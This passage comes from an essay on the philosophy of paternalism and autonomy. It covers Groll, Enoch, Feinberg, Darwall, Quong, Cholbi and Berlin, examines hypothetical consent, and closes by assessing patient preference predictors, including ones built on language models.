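Sharma and colleagues count a conversation as disempowering if it leaves the user with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that don't fit her values. This is closer to a loss of non-alienation than of sovereignty. They don't treat deference as bad in itself, so on their view someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS hasn't lost anything important. Mill might agree, but he would worry about a user who could no longer tell whether she had treated a friend badly. The researchers would too, if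 she needed that skill to live by her own values. They can't tell from their data whether users are losing such skills, because they couldn't follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

### When authorship costs too much

Anything that is merely good can be outweighed. If Clare's choice is worth something to her but her father can save her from a much greater loss, this argument gives him a reason to interfere. In Groll's terms, the argument makes her will at most substantially decisive.

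High stakes don't always favour the adviser, because choosing for oneself usually matters more in bigger decisions. A woman may gain very little from choosing her own car insurance and a great deal from choosing her own husband, although a bad husband can harm her far more than bad insurance. If the value of choosing grows as fast as the harm from a mistake, higher stakes favour neither side. The argument is weakest when a decision is dangerous but has little to do with the person's character or the life they want to lead, as is usually true of not wearing a seat belt.

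Defenders of authorship can also reply that interference seldom achieves its full intended benefit, as Clare's resentment showed. But this reply depends on a prediction about how people will react, and an adviser may know that Clare will get over it.

### Less choice now, more later

If autonomy is a good, perhaps people should have as much of it as possible over their whole lives. Suppose a woman of 25 wants to join a sect whose leader will decide where she lives, what she reads and whom she marries. If her brother stops her, he takes away one decision but preserves her freedom to make thousands of others. Mill considered a similar case, that of people who want to sell themselves into slavery, and thought the law should refuse to enforce such a contract.

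One reply is that making more decisions doesn't necessarily make someone more the author of her life. The man in the pit makes many decisions but has little control over how his life goes. If the woman's brother lets her decide everything except what she cares about most, it isn't obvious that he has made her more of an author. Enoch's view allows for this, since he thinks someone could be fully responsible for choosing a much less autonomous life. The choice would still be hers, though she would lose something by it.

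That reply is weaker when the alternative is death, as it may be for the smoker whose sister hides the cigarettes. Someone who wanted only to promote autonomy would hide them, and might also overrule one person to prevent two others from being overruled. Only a right to decide would rule out such interference, as with the argument from self-constitution.

### Choosing something worthless

Raz limits the value of autonomy in another way. He thinks it is valuable only when people use it to pursue what is good, so a blackmailer's life is no better because he chose his victims himself. He also thinks that a person who freely chooses something bad has a worse life than someone who drifts into it.

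Raz's limit applies to fewer mistakes than it may seem to. If Clare chooses teaching and turns out to be a mediocre teacher, she has still pursued something worthwhile. The same is true of a man who moves to the wrong town to be near his grandchildren. Most disagreements between people and better-informed advisers are about which of several decent options would go best, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

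It does apply to someone who spends every evening on slot machines, if that is as worthless as it looks. Raz still opposed criminalizing vices that harm nobody else. Prison takes away nearly all of a person's options, and he saw no practical way for a state to coerce people out of bad choices without also interfering with good ones. But an adviser may be able to interfere much more narrowly than a state can. A wife who quietly deletes a gambling app from her husband's phone leaves his worthwhile options as they were.

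Raz could say that the wife has manipulated her husband, which threatens his independence regardless of the app's value. He also thought that coercion and manipulation had come to express contempt for their victims, and Enoch cites him for the view that this can make coercion bad even where it doesn't reduce autonomy. That may explain what is wrong with deleting the app, but the explanation rests on the husband's standing, Scanlon's third reason, rather than on any good his gambling did him.

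### Choosing not to choose

More than a quarter of the people in the lottery experiment preferred to have a stranger choose for them. Some philosophers think that nobody who lives under another person's command is autonomous, even if she freely agreed to it. The difficulty, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, is that this view restricts autonomy to ways of life the philosopher approves of, and might not count nuns and soldiers as autonomous.

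Delegation is more plausibly one way of running one's own life. A woman who hates paperwork and hands her savings to an adviser has decided how to spend her time, and she can dismiss him if she dislikes the results. Delegation threatens her control over her life when she can no longer take decisions back, or no longer knows what she would want if she did. It may also defeat her purpose when a decision is valuable mainly because it expresses her. If someone else writes her wedding speech, for example, her husband may reasonably feel that he hasn't heard from her.

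People who dislike deciding are harder to fit into the theory. They may be missing a good, as someone with no interest in friendship might be. Or perhaps control over decisions is good only for people who care about it. Freundt and Herz, in *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, found that a preference for making one's own choices was widespread in nine countries but much stronger in some than in others. Such variation would be expected if the preference depends partly on upbringing, but it doesn't settle how much making one's own choices is worth.

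Either way, the value of running one's own life seems to vary between people and between decisions, but their right to refuse doesn't seem to vary in the same way. A patient who hates making decisions and would gladly have left this one to the doctor can still refuse a feeding tube as firmly as Bob did.

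## What gives a competent person the right to the final say?

In Groll's example, Carl, like Bob, needs a feeding tube. He understands that getting one means surgery, and he refuses. But he is confused about where he is, doesn't grasp the risks or the benefits, and thinks his doctor is plotting against him. He has never been able to make medical decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions. Carl's surrogate refuses the surgery, mainly because Carl so clearly doesn't want it.

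Neither man has the operation, because each refused it. But Carl's surrogate had to decide what was best for him, which depended partly on his wishes. Forcing surgery on a frightened man can do him more harm than good, especially if the treatment needs his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Getting his way may also be good for Carl in itself. Someone who understands too little to make a medical decision can still know enough about how he wants to live to benefit from shaping his own life.

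Carl's surrogate might reasonably decide the other way if Carl would die without the tube, but Bob's doctor may not operate even though Bob will die without it. In Groll's terms, Carl's will can be substantially decisive, but only Bob's is structurally decisive. At hospital ethics meetings Groll had attended, some clinicians gave the wishes of incompetent patients no weight and others wanted to respect them exactly as they respected everyone else's, and he thinks both groups were wrong.

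### "I have decided"

Suppose Bob's doctor considers his refusal, concludes that having his way would be better for him than having the tube, and tells him she has decided not to operate because he doesn't want it. Bob gets what he wants because he asked for it, but Groll thinks he could still object that the decision was never hers. She has treated him as the surrogate treated Carl. Presumably she would have operated if she had thought the tube would do him more good, so he has avoided surgery only because her assessment happened to match his wishes.

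Her mistake was to treat a demand as evidence. A claim gives people a reason to believe something only to the extent that it indicates the truth, so evidence against the claim weakens that reason.

A demand gets its force from the standing of the person who makes it. If a homeowner tells a builder to brick up a window, the builder can say he is certain the room will be too dark, but even if he's right, he isn't entitled to leave the window as it is. He would need evidence that the man giving the orders has no right to give them, such as a letter showing that he is only a lodger. Similarly, evidence that Bob misunderstood the operation or isn't competent can undermine his refusal, but evidence that he would be better off with the tube doesn't.

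### Acting for someone's good

Philosophers usually define paternalism as acting against a person's will for that person's own good. Groll thinks this leaves out people who don't yet have a view. Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. He would be very upset to find out, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so she isn't going against anything he has decided. In another version, Ernest badly wants her help and hasn't got round to asking, and Sabina pays without giving his wishes a thought. She does what he wants, but only by luck. (Whether it matters that someone would have agreed is a further question, which Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, approaches by separating non-alienation from sovereignty.)

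Groll therefore defines paternalism as acting for someone's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive. This definition covers Sabina and the doctor who says "I have decided". It also covers Carl's surrogate, who has done nothing wrong, so Groll needs a separate explanation of when paternalism is wrong.

The obvious explanation is that it is wrong when the other person has authority over the decision, as Bob does and Carl doesn't. Groll tests this with Eleanor, who owns a large company and is considering a ban on trans fats in its cafeteria to protect her employees' health. When she surveys them, they all oppose the ban, though not for very good reasons, and she introduces it anyway. Many people would think she had acted wrongly, but it sounds odd to say that her employees have a right to trans fats at work. Far fewer people would object if she had introduced the ban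 to cut the company's health-care costs.

Groll's example of Zella challenges the idea that Eleanor's employees have a narrower right, that nobody should make decisions for them *solely* for their own good. Zella's employees petition her for a ban because it would be good for them. She agrees and introduces it for that reason, though she doesn't believe she needs their permission. Her employees are as competent as Eleanor's, so if Eleanor has violated a right that comes with competence, Zella has too, yet hardly anyone would blame Zella.

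Groll concludes that the difference lies in the two employers' attitudes. On his "sound judgment account", it is wrong to act paternalistically towards a competent person partly because you think he will fail to judge well. Eleanor thinks this about her employees and Zella doesn't. Carl's surrogate doesn't think he is failing to use good judgment, because Carl lacks the capacity for it.

But people often judge badly, and others are often justified in expecting them to. If Eleanor is right about her employees, it isn't clear why it would be wrong for her to act on what she knows. Groll called this a hard question and left it open, saying that an answer would require an account of what makes autonomy valuable.

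### Hiding your own keys

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) returned to the narrower right and defended it. Suppose Fatima's doctors have warned her that she may lose her hearing within a year if she keeps going to loud concerts without earplugs. Her friend Rob hides her car keys to stop her going to a Napalm Death concert. He has obviously violated her right to use her own property. But now suppose that Fatima can get there only in Rob's car, and he hides his own keys because he knows she will take the car even without his permission.

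Groll thinks a competent person has a right to be the only one who acts solely for her own good, and that anyone else needs her authorisation to do so. This is why Groll thinks Rob wrongs Fatima, even though she has no right to his car. People who give birthday presents or donate to charity can normally assume they have authorisation, but Groll thinks they do something questionable if they don't care whether they have it.

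This right would reach much further than Bob's right to refuse surgery. Suppose an adviser won't lend a woman the deposit on a flat in London. On this view, he wrongs her if he refuses only because he thinks she would be unhappy there, but not if he refuses because he would rather keep his money. She might well resent the first reason more. But the right would be strange, because she could enforce it only by getting him to refuse for a different reason. She can dislike his attitude without having a claim against him, and the example of Rob's keys doesn't show that she has one.

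### The person as a country

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, compares a competent adult with a sovereign country. A region such as Scotland may run many of its own affairs, but it does so because a central government allows it to, and that government can withdraw its permission. A sovereign country doesn't need permission, and Feinberg thinks competent adults don't need it to govern themselves either.

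Feinberg compares a person's domain to a country's territory. The domain includes the person's body, privacy and property, and at least the major decisions about how to live, such as whom to marry and what career to enter. He sets its boundary using Mill's distinction between decisions that mainly affect oneself and decisions that directly affect others. A bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening, but gets up fresh for work every morning, is acting within his domain. His colleagues may be sad for him, and he could be doing something more useful with his evenings, but neither fact entitles others to interfere, just as no country is entitled to invade another for saddening its neighbours or failing to stimulate the world economy.

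Sovereignty is all or nothing. A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters violates its sovereignty, as does a squadron of jets over the capital, though the jets are far more serious. So people who believe in personal sovereignty can't defend seat-belt laws by calling them small intrusions. Feinberg says they would do better to limit sovereignty to critical decisions. But then someone has to settle which decisions are critical before sovereignty protects anyone, and an adviser who wants to interfere will also have an opinion on which ones are.

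The comparison also applies to the 25-year-old woman who wants to join a sect and whose brother could preserve her freedom by stopping her. Suppose the Canadian parliament voted to join the United States, and other countries used threats to prevent it. Feinberg thinks Canada could complain that they had violated its sovereignty, even though they had protected its future independence. If he is right, the brother can't justify stopping his sister by pointing to the decisions she will be able to make later.

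People think outsiders are sometimes justified in invading a country, for example to stop its government from massacring part of the population. Feinberg answers that the case for personal sovereignty is stronger, because the parts of a country are people with rights of their own, whereas a person's organs and desires have no rights for an outsider to protect. A more serious worry is that a country's independence may deserve respect partly because its people want to govern themselves. If so, national sovereignty depends on a claim that individuals already have, and it can't explain that claim.

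Feinberg admits he can't prove people are sovereign, and asks his readers to imagine being overruled. If you had only got a fact wrong, you would be glad to hear the truth. If you knew the facts but had different values, or were willing to take a bigger risk, you wouldn't want someone else's values to replace yours. You might even be knowingly giving up some of your own good for a cause.

This leaves out someone who hears the fact and doesn't believe it. A woman might learn that most people leave the London firm within a year and be wrongly convinced that she is an exception. She and her adviser have the same values, and correcting her hasn't worked. Feinberg points out that people who regret a choice often don't wish someone had forced them out of it. That is true of many bad jobs and some bad marriages, but some people sincerely wish someone had stopped them.

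### Making a demand

Stephen Darwall's explanation starts with one person making a demand of another. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), he uses the example of a man standing on your foot. You or a bystander could tell him that it hurts you and hope he cares. But you can also demand that he get off, which gives him a reason that depends on your standing to demand it and to hold him responsible if he refuses.

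For Darwall, respecting someone means recognising this standing, which is different from caring about her, or wanting her life to go well. A doctor who operated on Bob against his will might care about him a great deal. She would still fail to respect him, because she would be treating his refusal as information about his state of mind when he was telling her what she may not do.

Darwall also thinks that people can explain authority, obligation and valid demands only in terms of one another. Someone isn't entitled to obedience just because obeying her would do good, no matter how much good, a point he also makes against Raz. This explains well why an adviser doesn't gain control over a woman's decisions by knowing more about them. It is less help to someone who doubts that she has control herself, because the explanation is circular. It bases her right to make demands about her own life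 on her authority, and her authority on the validity of her demands.

### Rights that do people good

Groll lists Mill, Rawls and Raz among the philosophers who have tried to get out of this circle by deriving people's authority from the good it does. In the simplest version, people have a right to decide whenever deciding for themselves is good for them. That right doesn't protect them from an adviser who knows that deciding for themselves won't be good for them this time. Feinberg thinks Mill was tempted to say that interference always does a person more harm than it prevents. If true, that would remove the problem, but Feinberg thinks Mill never showed it and couldn't have.

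The argument is better when applied to a whole practice rather than to each decision. A referee disallows an offside goal even when it would have made the match more exciting, and football may be a better game because referees don't consider excitement. Similarly, patients may do best overall if doctors accept every competent refusal without asking whether it is wise. The doctor then has to treat Bob's will as decisive even when his choice is unwise, but the reason for the practice is still the good of patients.

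But the practice has to keep doing good, which depends on how reliable the doctors are. Suppose doctors disagree with 100 competent patients and are right in 60 of those cases. Overruling a patient who is wrong does 10 units of good, overruling one who is right does 10 units of harm, and every overruling does another 3 units of harm through fear and lost trust.

| Doctors are right in | Good done by overruling | Harm done by overruling | Result |
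|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cases in 100 | 600 | 400 + 300 | 100 worse |
| 90 cases in 100 | 900 | 100 + 300 | 500 better |

Patients should have a right to refuse with the less reliable doctors, but not with the more reliable ones unless each overruling does more than 8 units of harm. Defenders of the right can count the loss of control over one's own life as part of that harm. They can also argue that nobody knows in advance which doctors are right 90% of the time, and that a right isn't worth much if it lapses whenever someone claims to know better. These are strong arguments against letting officials or a profession overrule people, but they get weaker as an adviser's record becomes longer and easier to check.

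Feinberg also describes a view on which people's right to decide and their good are equally basic and have to be weighed against each other in each case. On this view, Bob's refusal has some weight of its own, but not the final say.

### The insult

Some philosophers start instead from why people resent paternalism. Begon's *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes two influential accounts that explain this resentment by what the paternalist thinks of the other person. Seana Shiffrin (2000) defines paternalism as substituting your own judgment or agency for someone else's, in a matter legitimately under their control, because you think yours is better. You needn't be trying to benefit them. Shiffrin would count it as paternalism if a man at a conference interrupted a woman's question to ask it himself because he thought he could put it more eloquently. Most people would understand why the woman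 was annoyed, but few philosophers agree with Shiffrin that such cases are paternalism.

Jonathan Quong's account of paternalism (2011) covers only attempts to improve someone's life. Such an attempt is paternalistic if its motive is a negative judgment about that person's ability to manage their own good, because of poor reasoning, weak willpower or trouble controlling their emotions. One of his examples is refusing to lend a friend £50 in case he spends it on heroin. Quong thinks paternalism wrongs people by treating them as inferior, as if they temporarily lacked the ability to pursue their own good.

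On Quong's account, an adviser makes a negative judgment about a woman only if he expects her to choose badly even when she has the information. Merely knowing more than she does isn't an insult. If he has heard that the London firm is about to close and she hasn't, he needn't think badly of her and can just tell her.

Peter de Marneffe doubts that even this has to be insulting. Governments replace drivers' judgment with their own whenever they set a speed limit, and drivers don't normally feel that they are being treated as stupid. The government may think only that drivers make the same mistakes as everyone else. *Paternalism at a Distance* draws a similar distinction between the judgment that a government can do better for people and the attitude that it is superior to them.

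Enoch made a more general objection in 2016. Suppose a woman has given up four diets in two years, and her husband expects her to give up the fifth. If the evidence strongly supports that expectation, he doesn't wrong her by holding it. The same is true if he doubts that she can keep to a diet at all, because whether she has that ability is a question of fact. As Begon reports Enoch's view, the wrong lies in acting on the belief. The woman's autonomy gives her husband an exclusionary reason not to let his low expectations count when he decides what to do. He can expect her to fail, and tell her so if she asks, but he shouldn't lock the fridge to stop her from breaking the diet.

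Shiffrin and Quong could reply that they meant actions all along, and that the insult lies in treating someone according to a low opinion of her. But people often do this without insulting anyone. If a child is drowning and the best swimmer on the beach tells the others to stay out of the water, he is acting on a low opinion of their swimming, and they have no complaint. The wife has a complaint because what she eats is her decision. Shiffrin's definition already includes this, since it covers only matters under a person's legitimate control. Groll also quotes her as saying that a full account would need a theory of people's rights to autonomy. So the insult can't explain why anyone has the right, though it can make a violation of it worse.

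Van Oosterum argues in *Paternalism and Exclusion* (2024) that exclusionary reasons don't explain why paternalism is wrong, and that they fit badly with the common view that a good enough reason can justify it. If Bob's refusal excludes his own good from his doctor's decision, no benefit to him could justify operating. Defenders of exclusion could say that it no longer applies when the stakes are high enough. But unless they can explain why it stops there, they seem to be weighing Bob's good against his refusal.

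### Interfering with someone's reasoning

In *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, Cholbi (2016) thinks the basic wrong of paternalism is that it intrudes on people's ability to make decisions, and that this is why it insults them. He divides the ability into three powers: seeing options as worth considering, choosing between them, and carrying out the choice.

Cholbi's example is a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. She could try to keep him from seeing the appeal of alcohol by taking him only to restaurants that don't serve it and interfering in his friendships so that none of his friends drink. She could let him consider drinking but lie about how dangerous it is. Or, if he has already decided not to drink, she could hide a hard-drinking friend's call inviting him out. Cholbi thinks keeping him from seeing the appeal is the worst of these and hiding the call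 the mildest. If she controls what he considers, she also controls what he can choose and what he will then try to do. If she hides the call, she is at least helping him do what he has decided to do, and she doubts only whether he will keep to his decision.

Paternalism can still be justified under this ranking, but a benefit large enough to excuse hiding the call might not excuse the lies. The ranking also explains why an adviser who hid the teacher-training course from Clare would interfere more with her decision than one who spent all afternoon arguing against teaching. George Tsai, whom Cholbi cites, thinks someone can act paternalistically even by giving a person sound reasons, if she isn't allowed to think them through. An adviser might, for example, bury her in reasons while pressing for a quick answer.

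The ranking is less convincing about Bob. Cholbi says that tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert is milder, considered only as paternalism, than misleading her about how good it is, though the use of force may still make tying her up worse overall. By the same reasoning, operating on Bob against his will might be milder paternalism than exaggerating the benefits of the tube until he agreed. Cholbi thinks that overriding people's informed choices generally interferes with their power to choose, so he could answer that a forced operation does this to Bob. But Bob used that power without interference. His doctor left his reasoning alone and ignored its conclusion, which suggests that she violated his authority to have that conclusion followed.

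Cholbi argues that advisers should respect people's ability to reason even when they reason poorly. People can have this ability and use it badly, so respect for it can't depend on their using it well every time. He borrows the idea of "opacity respect" from the political philosopher Ian Carter. Once someone has the minimum abilities of a moral agent, other people shouldn't treat her differently because of how good they think those abilities are. They may not be able to help noticing that she reasons badly, but they should set that aside, as a judge sets aside hearsay.

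Voting is a familiar example. A professor of politics gets one vote, and so does someone who chooses candidates by their appearance. The professor's greater knowledge doesn't put the other voter below the minimum level of competence, and an adviser's greater knowledge doesn't put the person he advises below it either, however large the gap between them. Exactly where the minimum lies is a separate question. But equal votes are partly a matter of fairness between people who have to live under the same government. Only Bob has to live with the feeding tube, so his right to decide doesn't come from fairness between him and his doctor.

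### An adviser who means no insult

Suppose the adviser has told the woman everything he knows about the job in London. She has understood him and still means to take it. He is justifiably certain that she will regret it, and he could stop her by ringing the firm and withdrawing her application. He doesn't look down on her. He has made the same sort of mistake himself and wishes someone had stopped him.

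If her adviser makes the call, it is hard to see that as an insult, and if his record is good enough, a right justified by its benefits may not protect her. She would still have a serious complaint, which is that it was her application. Feinberg and Darwall take this complaint as basic, and her adviser's being right about the job doesn't answer it. On Cholbi's view she also has a complaint, as long as she is minimally competent, though a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

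This may not satisfy someone who doesn't already think her life is hers to run, because neither Feinberg nor Darwall derives her authority from anything such a person would have to accept. But the adviser also relies on an undefended claim. Even if the job will make her miserable, it doesn't follow that he is the one entitled to ring the firm, since her mother, her bank manager or a stranger who had read her file might be just as certain.

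## Can what a person would have chosen replace what they did choose?

Suppose the adviser does ring the London firm and withdraw the woman's application. When she complains that it was her application, he answers that she would have asked him to make the call if she had known the firm as well as he does. He is appealing to hypothetical consent, which is consent that a person would have given under stated conditions but did not give.

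What a person would have chosen can sometimes justify acting without their consent. Enoch begins with an unconscious woman who will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for one, but most people would let them go ahead because she would surely have agreed if she had been awake. In another of his examples, a man is about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe, and a stranger who doesn't speak his language holds him back. The man hasn't consented, and he may be shouting at the stranger to let go, but he would have changed his plans if he had known of the danger.

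### Two objections to hypothetical consent

One objection is that consent, as a power, has no effect until someone uses it. If a neighbour takes your car, your permission would have made that acceptable, but you didn't give it. Enoch compares hypothetical consent to hypothetical water, which doesn't relieve thirst.

The other objection is that hypothetical consent is redundant. The unconscious woman would have agreed for some reason, perhaps because she wants to go on living and see her friends again, and that reason already seems enough to justify giving her the blood. Enoch presents this as the "transitivity argument", in which the "normative upshot" is whatever the hypothetical consent is supposed to achieve, such as making the transfusion permissible.

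1. The normative upshot holds because of the hypothetical consent.
2. The person would consent because of certain underlying reasons.
3. If one thing holds because of a second, and the second because of a third, then the first holds because of the third.
4. Therefore, the normative upshot holds because of the underlying reasons.
5. Therefore, the hypothetical consent does no work in justifying the normative upshot.

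If this is right, the adviser gains nothing by saying that the woman would have agreed. He still has only his reasons for thinking the job is bad for her, and she has already heard those and decided to take it.

Enoch accepts the argument as far as step 4 but denies that step 5 follows. Substances with different physical structures can all dissolve in water. If a biologist wants to explain something that happens to all of them, the best explanation may be that they dissolve, even though each dissolves because of its own structure. Similarly, the unconscious woman might have consented because she feared death, because she always obeys doctors, or because she wanted to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her in all of these cases but not in cases where she would have refused, then what matters for their decision is that she would have consented, whatever her reasons.

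This reply works well for modest conditions, such as "if she had been awake" or "if he had known about the bridge". Enoch thinks it may fail for "if she had been rational". To predict what a perfectly rational woman would accept, the adviser mostly has to work out which reasons are good, so he might as well argue about the reasons.

### Fear of needles and religious faith

To show that hypothetical consent does sometimes matter, Enoch compares two more unconscious patients who need blood. One is a Christian Scientist whose religion, in Enoch's example, forbids transfusions. The other is terrified of needles. Enoch thinks the doctors may treat the frightened patient. He isn't sure whether they may treat the Christian Scientist, but he is confident that treating her is harder to justify.

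Both patients would have refused if they had been awake, so their hypothetical answers can't explain the difference. Enoch explains it by the depth of their commitments, using Frankfurt's idea that people endorse some of their desires and not others. The frightened man probably sees his fear as an affliction and would like to be rid of it. Once he is unconscious, nobody has to hold him down, so the main problem is gone. The Christian Scientist's faith is part of who she takes herself to be, and a transfusion would go against it whether or not she was awake.

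This changes the original idea, because her commitments now seem to matter more than the answer she would have given. Enoch tries to separate the two with the example of a weak-willed Christian Scientist, who is as committed as anyone but would have given in and asked for a transfusion to save his life. If he is unconscious, his commitments count against the transfusion and his hypothetical consent counts in favour of it. Enoch doesn't know what the doctors should do, but he suspects that both matter.

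### Passing the salt

In Enoch's other main example, which is much less dramatic, a father asks his daughter for the salt, and she won't pass it because she is worried about his health. He tells her that he understands the risk, but it is his body and he wants the salt. If she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy by violating his sovereignty, even though she hasn't alienated him from any of his deep commitments.

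Whether hypothetical consent can replace actual consent depends on the purpose of actual consent. When the purpose is non-alienation, doctors can sometimes achieve it by doing what the patient would have agreed to. When the purpose is sovereignty, hypothetical consent can't replace actual consent, because the father has decided to have the salt, and what he would have decided in other conditions is irrelevant. Enoch thinks this is why hypothetical consent can't make sex permissible after someone has said no. He also thinks a dictator would still be a dictator even if he ruled in line with all his subjects' deep commitments.

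This doesn't make sovereignty absolute. Enoch allows that doctors might be justified in giving blood to a conscious patient who refuses it only because he is afraid of needles. But they would be overruling him to save his life, and couldn't say that he had, in a sense, agreed.

### An adviser who always knows what she would choose

Suppose the woman's adviser never makes a mistake about what she would choose under any conditions. Even if he used this knowledge to make every decision fit her commitments, she would not have the last word on anything.

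Even if all his predictions are correct, they may not settle what she "would have chosen", because her choice can vary with the conditions. Suppose he knows that she would take the job after a good night's sleep, turn it down after a week at the firm, and take it again after a month there, when she had made some friends. He has to pick one set of conditions, and no further fact about her choices determines which. He may have a good argument that the week at the firm is the fairest test, but that is an argument about how she should decide, and he could put it to her.

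If he tells her that she would want to leave within a week, she has excellent evidence against the job. If she then turns it down, he can rely on her actual decision and doesn't need a hypothetical one. If she believes him and takes the job anyway, he can no longer say that she would have agreed with him if she had known. He would have to say that she would have agreed under some more demanding condition, such as having vividly imagined that week. But the more demanding the condition, the less the woman who meets it may resemble the woman he is advising.

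### The better-informed self

Some philosophers think a person's good is determined by what an improved version of her would want. In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he were fully informed and made no errors of reasoning. In an example from the same year, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and homesick and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

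Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, because the two are in different positions. The informed Lonnie knows every street in the town and doesn't need a map, but the actual Lonnie may badly need one.

This is a theory of what is good for Lonnie, and it doesn't settle who decides what he drinks. A friend who accepted the theory could conclude that Lonnie is wrong about the milk, but she would need another argument to justify taking the glass from him.

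Connie Rosati doubts that the informed self can speak for the actual person, even about what is good for her. In *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), she points out that full information would have to include a vivid sense of what each possible life is like, and that acquiring it could change someone's character. A version of Clare who knew from the inside what forty careers are like might be bored by children, or have lost the patience that made teaching suit Clare. Clare could reasonably ask why this person's wishes for her should count for more than those of a well-travelled relative.

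Rosati later suggested that an improved self's advice bears on someone's good only if the actual person would care about it when thinking clearly in ordinary conditions. Advice to Lonnie would probably pass this test, since he wants to feel better and would welcome advice from a version of himself who knew how. A novice nun might not want advice from a version of herself who had vividly imagined every pleasure she was giving up. She could think that such a person had become worse at judging what her vows were worth.

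### A patient's "true self"

In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe uses a similar idea to distinguish two ways of overruling patients. In one example, a doctor gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness who has refused it on religious grounds. Ben-Moshe calls this external paternalism because the doctor relies on the view of the surrounding society, which considers such beliefs mistaken.

In the contrasting example, a fall from a horse has paralysed Mr. R. from the neck down, and he can't breathe without a ventilator. A few days later, with his mind unimpaired, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. But two years earlier he had imagined such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse his request because the shock of the accident has cut him off from his long-held values. This is internal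 paternalism, because the intern judges the request by Mr. R.'s own values.

Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, especially if the patient could come to accept the standard by thinking it over. This also limits how long the paternalism can last. If Mr. R. talks about his situation for a long time and still wants to die, his doctors should concede that this may be what he really wants.

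This is a persuasive argument for giving Mr. R. some time, but it is more worrying as an argument for overruling him, because an appeal to someone's true self can also count against saving that person's life. Ben-Moshe says that if a Jehovah's Witness suddenly agrees to accept blood, there is some reason to doubt that the choice is fully autonomous. Ben-Moshe doesn't suggest refusing the blood, but a doctor who put the true self first might let a man die while he was asking for help. Enoch thinks it is clear that doctors should give a transfusion to a conscious Christian Scientist who gives in and asks for one, and he mentions the patient's sovereignty as one possible reason.

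Ben-Moshe also describes a Jehovah's Witness who says he most values obeying God, even if it kills him, and also says he most values seeing his daughter graduate next spring. Ben-Moshe takes the inconsistency as a reason to doubt that the patient's refusal is fully autonomous. But many religious people with families could say both things, and the inconsistency doesn't show which value he would keep if he had to give one up. A doctor who doesn't share his faith may well assume he would choose to see his daughter graduate. The doctor would then be imposing an outside standard while sincerely believing it was the patient's own, a danger Ben-Moshe warns doctors about.

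### Coercion in the name of a "real" self

Isaiah Berlin thought the same mistake had helped to justify tyranny. In *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958), he traced how the attractive idea of being one's own master can turn into its opposite. People first divide themselves into a higher self that reasons and a lower self that has cravings. They then identify the higher self with something larger than the individual, such as a nation, a church or a class. Its leaders can then claim to know what everyone's "real" self wants, and to be setting people free by forcing them to do it.

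Berlin accepted that coercing people for their own good is sometimes justified, but he rejected the further claim that their real selves have agreed and so they have not really been coerced. He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone would choose if he were different with what he actually chooses.

Leaders have usually been wrong about what people want, but even an adviser who never erred about the woman's deepest values could still be guilty of the impersonation. If he withdraws her application and says, "I overruled you because you would have been miserable", she can argue about whether misery was a good enough reason. But if he says, "You didn't really want the job", he leaves her with nothing to object to, because on his account nobody has overruled her.

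### How well can anyone predict a patient's wishes?

When a patient can't decide, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a close relative, what the patient would have chosen. This standard is known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates its factual question of what the patient would have decided from its moral claim that the surrogate should make that same decision.

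Surrogates aren't very good at predicting what a person would have chosen. Researchers test them by asking people who can still decide for themselves what they would choose in imaginary cases, then asking their relatives to guess the answers. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) cites a 2006 review as finding that even close relatives are rarely right more than 68% of the time. If there are only two options, random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

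This is why some bioethicists want computers to help. Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed the original patient preference predictor, which would use surveys to find out how people with different backgrounds want doctors to treat them. Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, imagines that 90% of unmarried 34-year-old men with degrees prefer one treatment, 8% prefer another, and 2% don't mind. If doctors gave all such men the more popular treatment, 8 in 100 would get one they didn't want.

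In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024), Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues proposed a personalized version, a large language model trained further on the patient's own emails, blog posts and other records. By April 2026, they had not finished or formally tested a prototype. But in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they report that other researchers had built a similar system with different machine-learning methods, and that it was right up to 70.6% of the time. At best, that is about three percentage points above the 68% that relatives rarely exceed.

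Earp and colleagues expect language models to do better. They cite a study in which a model used interviews to predict people's general attitudes and values about 85% as accurately as the same people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Marchegiani (2026) replies in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the model in that study could consult the full interview as it made its predictions, whereas the proposed predictor would have to learn from years of messages through training. The study also didn't include questions about medical treatment. It shows that language models can learn a lot about someone from a long interview, but not yet that they can predict whether she would want a ventilator.

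Researchers also can't check these predictions in the cases that matter most. If the doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask her whether the prediction was right. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her mind, so her answer may not show what she would have chosen at the time.

### Would an accurate prediction respect the patient?

Sharadin's objection applies no matter how accurate the predictor becomes. He imagines that you have left written instructions refusing extensive palliative care in exactly the circumstances you are now in. The hospital provides it anyway, because there is a 99.94% chance that someone with your characteristics would prefer it. Nobody proposes using predictors this way, and most people would think you had a serious complaint. But people are sometimes wrong about their own preferences, so if the probability is high enough, the hospital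 may be more likely than you to be right about what you want.

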